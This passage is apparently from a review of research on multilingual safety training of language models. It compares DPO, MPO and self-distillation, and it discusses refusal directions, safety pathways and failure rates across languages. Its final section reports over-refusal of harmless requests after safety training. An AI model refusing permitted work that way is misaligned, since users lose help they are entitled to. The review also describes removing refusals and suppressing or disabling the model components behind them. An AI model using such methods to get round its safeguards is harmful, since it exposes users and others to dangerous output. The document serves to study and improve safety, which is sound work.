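| DPO, English only | 1.8% | 3.3% | 1.2% | 9.1% |
| DPO, six higher-resource languages | 2.6% | 3.9% | 0.6% | 5.2% |
| DPO, all except English | 1.4% | 2.9% | 1.2% | 2.9% |
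| DPO, all 12 languages | 1.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% |

Training on English pairs alone restored most refusals in every language. Across all 12 languages, it cut the average harmful-answer rate from 59.4% to 2.5% in the smaller model and from 67.9% to 5.1% in the larger one. But the larger model still gave harmful answers to 13.5% of the Slovak requests and 19.8% of the Slovenian ones. After balanced training on all 12 languages, the Slovak and Slovenian rates were 0.7% and 1.5%.

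Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that English-only training doesn't ensure safety in other languages. The 70B results support this, but the 8B results are less clear. They write that balanced training gave the lowest rates for both models, but their table shows an average of 3.5% for the 8B model after balanced training and 2.5% after English-only training. The balanced mix was also 12 times as large, so its advantage in the 70B model could come from the number of pairs as well as the variety of languages.

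Starting from Llama may make transfer look easier than it is. Llama's original training had already taught it to refuse in several languages, and some of the effect of that training may have survived the removal. English DPO could then have reactivated refusal across languages, which may be easier than teaching it for the first time.

Rates in different languages aren't directly comparable either, because models wrote the requests separately in each language. With its refusals removed, the 8B model gave harmful answers to 74.7% of the English requests but only 26.2% of the German ones. Comparing checkpoints on the same language avoids this problem.

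The researchers also trained the 8B model on each of the other 11 languages alone. English was the best source overall, followed by French, with an average harmful-answer rate of 3.5% over all 12 test languages. Latvian was the worst, at 20.8%. A model trained only on Latvian pairs still gave harmful answers to 35% of the English requests.

In seven of the 11 languages, English pairs even worked better than pairs in the language itself. In Latvian, for example, the harmful-answer rate was 6.2% after English training and 8.1% after Latvian training. Noisier data may be part of the reason. A researcher who checked 100 examples per language judged 93 of the rejected English answers dangerous, but only 63 of the Latvian ones, and a model learns little about what to refuse from a rejected answer that is harmless. However, German was a much better source than Latvian, even though only 57 of its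 100 rejected answers were judged dangerous.

Krasnodębska and colleagues report better transfer between related languages. After training on Slovak, the model gave harmful answers least often in Czech (4.6%), compared with 5.0% in Slovak itself. But for Lithuanian and Latvian, also related, training on one reduced harmful answers in the other much less than training on English did.

### Refusals in the wrong language

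A refusal can be safe but written in a language the user can't read. The table shows how often the 8B model answered in the language of the request.

| Language | Original chat model | Refusals removed | DPO, English only | DPO, all 12 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 100% | 88.1% | 44.6% | 56.9% |
| French | 99.9% | 97.9% | 95.1% | 22.3% |
| Czech | 99.9% | 82.1% | 40.8% | 82.4% |
| Slovak | 99.9% | 73.8% | 23.4% | 62.5% |
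| Slovenian | 98.6% | 87.1% | 43.7% | 42.3% |

After English-only training, the share of the 8B model's answers that were in the right language fell by 41 to 50 percentage points in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian, although the paper's text describes the drop as nearly 40%. Nearly all of the 70B model's answers stayed in the right language. The one clear exception was Italian after balanced training, at 86.1%.

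Balanced training did not prevent the loss. Averaged over all 12 languages, the share of requests that the 8B model answered in the same language fell from about 91% to 68% after either kind of training. The share of German requests that got German answers fell from 88.1% to 17.0% after German-only training, even though every request and answer in the training data was in German.

DPO on same-language pairs may cause such drift as a side effect, since the loss doesn't reward the model for staying in German. ORPO might limit it. The starting checkpoint was already less reliable than Llama's original chat model, which may explain why the 8B runs drifted so far.

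Combining the two measures changes which model looks best. After English-only training, 96.4% of the 8B model's answers to Slovak requests were not harmful, but only 23.4% were in Slovak, so between about 20% and 23% met both conditions. About 88% of the original chat model's answers met both, even though a much larger share of its answers were harmful.

The shift to English may have helped keep harmful-answer rates low, if the model refuses more reliably once it has begun answering in English. Krasnodębska and colleagues warn that forcing smaller models to keep to the user's language can make them less safe. They don't report how often answers in each language were harmful, so their results don't test this explanation.

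OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b shows the same trade-off. It gave harmful answers at most 2% of the time in every language, the lowest rate among the released models tested. But it almost always refused with the same English sentence, and in the 11 languages other than English, only about 10% of its answers were in the user's language.

### Toxic text

Krasnodębska and colleagues also ran the 8B checkpoints on two toxicity benchmarks. RTP-LX covers all 12 languages, and PolygloToxicityPrompts covers eight. The table gives the average share of answers that the safety classifiers labeled harmful.

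| 8B checkpoint | RTP-LX | PolygloToxicityPrompts |
|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 5.8% | 7.3% |
| Refusals removed | 18.1% | 19.3% |
| DPO, English only | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| DPO, all 12 languages | 2.2% | 3.0% |

English-only training worked at least as well as balanced training here, in line with what Li, Yong and Bach had found. In the lower-resource languages of RTP-LX, the rate fell from 15.7% to 0.4%. The training data contained refusals of harmful requests, not polite continuations of rude text, so the effect also carried over to a different kind of task.

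Training against toxicity may transfer more easily than training to refuse harmful requests because it requires less understanding. A model can often avoid a slur by making a few words less likely, but to refuse a request it has to work out what the user intends. The English-trained model may also have avoided toxic text by refusing to continue or by replying in English. These scores don't distinguish such answers from a polite reply in Polish.

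### A direction for refusal

One explanation for transfer involves the model's activations, the long list of numbers that represents the text as the model reads a prompt. These numbers can be treated as a point in space. Earlier research found that a single direction in this space largely controls refusal. Moving the activations along it makes the model more likely to refuse, and moving them the other way makes it less likely.

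*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) reported that languages share this direction. Directions calculated from English, German, Chinese and Thai prompts each controlled refusals in other languages, and they were roughly parallel. A shared direction would explain how English training can affect refusals in other languages, because changing the direction in English would change it for all of them.

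The same paper also gives a reason why refusals can still fail. In languages other than English, the model's activations for harmful and harmless prompts often overlap, so the model doesn't reliably detect when to use its refusal mechanism.

Yoruba was the only clearly lower-resource language among the 14 in that study. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) repeated the experiments on Qwen 2.5 14B and added three more lower-resource languages: Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. Separation in the table is a silhouette score, which is close to 1 when harmful and harmless prompts form distinct groups and close to 0 when the groups overlap.

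| Language | Harmful requests the model did not refuse | Same, with the English direction strengthened | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | – | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 1% | 0.169 |
| Yoruba | 61.5% | – | 0.085 |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 43% | 0.065 |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 41% | 0.046 |

Strengthening the English direction nearly eliminated unrefused requests in Belarusian but left more than 40% unrefused in Tajik and Bashkir. These percentages overstate the danger somewhat, since they count every answer that isn't a refusal, harmful or not. Before the intervention, about 24% of the Belarusian answers were not refusals, but only 16% were harmful.

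Transfer was also asymmetric. The Belarusian direction controlled English refusals almost as well as the English direction did, while the Bashkir direction had almost no effect on them. Ivanova concludes that a direction transfers only if it comes from a language in which the model already refuses fairly reliably. This makes sense because researchers find the direction by contrasting harmful prompts with harmless ones, and if the model hardly distinguishes the two in Bashkir, the contrast is mostly noise.

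To compare languages with different starting points, Ivanova uses a normalised effect:

Δ = (c_after − c_before) / (1 − c_before)

where c is the share of harmful requests that the model doesn't refuse, before and after researchers use a direction to suppress refusals. Δ is 1 if every remaining refusal disappears and 0 if nothing changes. Ivanova says that the Tajik direction has little effect on any language, but the published figures for Belarusian, 0.247 before and 0.72 after, give a Δ of about 0.63. The Tajik direction is therefore weaker than the English one but not useless.

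The study covers one model, so the exact pattern may not hold for others. But it suggests a limit to English safety data. This data can strengthen a model's response to requests it detects as harmful, but it may do little for harmful requests in Bashkir if the model doesn't detect them.

### Shared pathways

Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bridges Safety?*, looked for connections between neurons instead of a single direction. In each language, they identified neurons that mattered more for refusing harmful requests than for answering ordinary ones, then traced which of these influenced each other, or became active together, in neighbouring layers. They call these chains safety pathways. A small part of each language's pathways also appeared in English.

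Disabling these shared pathways in Qwen3-8B raised the average attack success rate in the other languages from 32.5% to 91.7%. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen connections left it at 32.3%. In Llama 3.1 8B, disabling the shared pathways raised the rate from 31.4% to 52.7%, compared with 31.2% for random connections. Even before any pathways were disabled, the models were better at refusing harmful requests in languages that shared more pathways with English.

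The random control makes it unlikely that arbitrary damage of this size would have had the same effect. In Qwen3, however, disabling all of a language's safety pathways raised the rate to only 82.7%, less than disabling just the part shared with English did, which is hard to explain. The effects of individual pathways evidently don't add up simply, so the size of the increase doesn't measure how much of the refusal behaviour is shared.

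Miao and colleagues and Ivanova agree that refusals in other languages depend on what those languages share with English, but they differ on why refusals fail. Miao and colleagues argue that the model understands a harmful request but that the request never reaches the pathways for refusing. In their example, a model correctly answers a general-knowledge question in a language but complies with a harmful request in the same language. Ivanova's separation scores suggest that the model may not recognise the harm. Either explanation could be true, depending on the language.

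### Matching English confidence

If the model's English refusals are its best, developers can use them as a target. Zhao and colleagues do this by comparing how likely the model is to give a safe answer y⁺ and an unsafe one y⁻ to the same request. They calculate a reward gap from the average log-probability per token:

g = log π(y⁺ | x) / |y⁺| − log π(y⁻ | x) / |y⁻|

Dividing by the number of tokens matters because refusals are usually shorter than harmful answers. The table shows the gaps and failure rates for Llama 3.1 8B.

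| | English | Chinese | Korean | Arabic | Bengali | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward gap | 1.58 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Failure rate | 9% | 22% | 50% | 15% | 55% | 57% |

With a gap of 1.58, a typical token of the safe answer is about 4.9 times as probable as a typical token of the unsafe one. In Swahili, the ratio is only about 1.05, so the model has almost no preference for refusing.

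Their method, multilingual reward gap optimization (MPO), trains the gap in each language towards the English one:

MPO loss = (β g − g_English)² + ‖h − h₀‖²

g_English is the original model's gap for the English version of the same pair, and it stays fixed. The second term protects the model's English abilities by keeping its internal representation h of the English prompt close to the original value h₀. Unlike DPO, which always rewards a wider gap, MPO penalises the model for overshooting its target.

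Zhao and colleagues used 100 preference pairs machine-translated from English into each of seven languages. They tested the models on MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful requests that native speakers translated by hand. In Llama 3.1 8B, MPO lowered the average failure rate from 31.9% to 6.0%, compared with 14.7% for DPO on the same data. The difference was largest in Swahili, where DPO lowered the rate only from 37.8% to 37.1%, while MPO lowered it to 10.8%.

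The results depended heavily on the target language. When Zhao and colleagues used the Bengali gap as the target instead of the English one, the average failure rate rose to 58.2%. Because the Bengali gap is close to zero, their formula trained the model to favor safe and unsafe answers about equally in every language. With Arabic, where Llama already refused fairly well, the rate fell to 17.0%. This fits Ivanova's finding that transfer depends on how well the model refuses in the source language.

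Miao and colleagues report a larger improvement than MPO's from training only the safety pathways, which contain less than 1% of the model's parameters. Their method lowered Gemma 2 9B's average failure rate on MultiJail across five languages from 12.3% to 2.3%, while MPO lowered it to 7.4%. But their figures for MPO and the original model match Zhao and colleagues' to the second decimal place, so Miao and colleagues probably copied those figures. Differences in grading could therefore account for some of the advantage.

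### Learning from the model's own English reasoning

MPO still needs a safe and an unsafe answer to every request, while *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) needs only the requests and their translations. It uses the same model as both teacher and student. The student gets a harmful request in, say, Bengali. The teacher gets the same request in both Bengali and English, with an instruction to reason in English before answering in Bengali.

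Before any training, this extra context lowered the average failure rate on MultiJail across ten languages from 21.2% to 3.8% in Llama 3 8B, and from 22.0% to 0.3% in Llama 2 7B. So the models could already refuse most of these requests and write the refusal in the user's language, but the request in that language often didn't trigger a refusal.

Training teaches the student to respond as the teacher does without the extra context. In the version that learns from the student's own answers, the student writes an answer, and the loss compares the two sets of probabilities at each token t:

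loss = average over t of wₜ × KL(studentₜ ‖ teacherₜ)

The teacher's parameters stay fixed. The weight wₜ is high when the teacher gives one next token a high probability and the student gives that token a low one. This concentrates training on the points where an answer turns into a refusal or into compliance.

Qin and colleagues trained on requests in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali, and tested on those four languages and six others. They also ran DPO and MPO on GPT-4o's safe and unsafe answers to the same requests. The table gives average failure rates on MultiJail.

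| Model | Before | DPO | MPO | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 20.3% | 14.1% | 14.9% | 5.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 21.7% | 19.5% | 12.4% | 10.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 22.0% | 18.7% | 19.7% | 2.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 21.2% | 8.4% | 11.8% | 2.0% |

Self-distillation did best on all four models. MPO did worse than DPO on three of them, so MPO's large lead in Zhao and colleagues' experiment may depend on the model and the data. MPO also raised Llama 3's failure rate in English from 2.5% to 5.4%.

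Safety also improved in languages absent from training. Llama 3's failure rate fell from 69.5% to 4.1% in Swahili and from 39.4% to 5.1% in Javanese. Qwen3's failure rate in Swahili remained at 67.6%, but invalid answers accounted for 61.0 points of that and unsafe answers for only 6.7. In one example, the trained model correctly identified a request as harmful in its English reasoning, then wrote nonsense in Swahili. Better safety training can't fix this because the model needs to learn to write Swahili.

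These scores come from automated judges, which can be more lenient towards lower-resource languages. To check for this, Qin and colleagues took answers from Qwen3 and Llama 3 that GPT-4o had already graded, from a second set of requests, and had GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model GLM-5.2 grade them too. All three judges found large improvements. Human checkers agreed with GPT-4o on more than 97% of a sample, but they read the answers in English translation, so they wouldn't have noticed a refusal that sounds rude or confusing in Javanese.

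All these methods also use the model's English judgement of what is harmful as the standard. Zhao and colleagues defend this by arguing that safety rules apply to everyone, but Ivanova notes that what a model should refuse can vary with culture and law. Instructions for a bomb are dangerous everywhere, while a joke about a head of state is illegal only in some countries. An English standard could therefore make a model too strict in one language and too permissive in another.

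### Refusing harmless requests

Every request in RefusEU is harmful and every preferred answer is a refusal, so a model can lower its loss by refusing everything. To prevent this, safety data also needs harmless requests with helpful answers.

Krasnodębska and colleagues found almost no loss on Global MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. The 8B model averaged 52.4% across 11 languages before DPO, 52.4% after English-only training and 52.0% after balanced training. The 70B model scored 73.0%, 72.9% and 72.7% in the same three conditions.

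Performance fell more on harmless writing tasks, such as rephrasing a sentence or making a polite request. The models were given 50 of these tasks per language, and another model scored how well each answer did the task from 1 to 5. After balanced training, the 70B model's average fell from 4.53 to 4.32 in the higher-resource languages and from 4.15 to 3.31 in the lower-resource ones. Some of these failures may have been refusals, but the scores don't separate a refusal from a poor answer. Several entries for other checkpoints are identical in the fluency and correctness tables, which makes finer comparisons unreliable.

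Qin and colleagues found that safety training can severely reduce a model's performance on a knowledge test. They instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B on safe answers to requests in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali. Its score on a multilingual test then fell from 62.5% to 28.3% in English, from 53.1% to 5.1% in German and from 55.3% to 5.0% in French. Guessing among the four options would give about 25%, so in German and French the model must often have failed to choose any of them. It may have refused the questions or lost the expected answer format. The damage spread to languages that weren't in the safety data and was worse there than in English. DPO lowered the average score over 15 languages from 48.2% to 41.5%, while self-distillation left it unchanged.

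Knowledge tests don't include the harmless questions that a cautious model is most likely to refuse, such as one about poisonous plants from a worried parent. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) describes a more direct test, which pairs harmless prompts with similar harmful ones and counts how many of the harmless prompts a model refuses on safety grounds. It reports the results separately for each language, including 16 languages held out of training. Without that breakdown, a low average refusal rate could hide a language in which the model refuses nearly everything.
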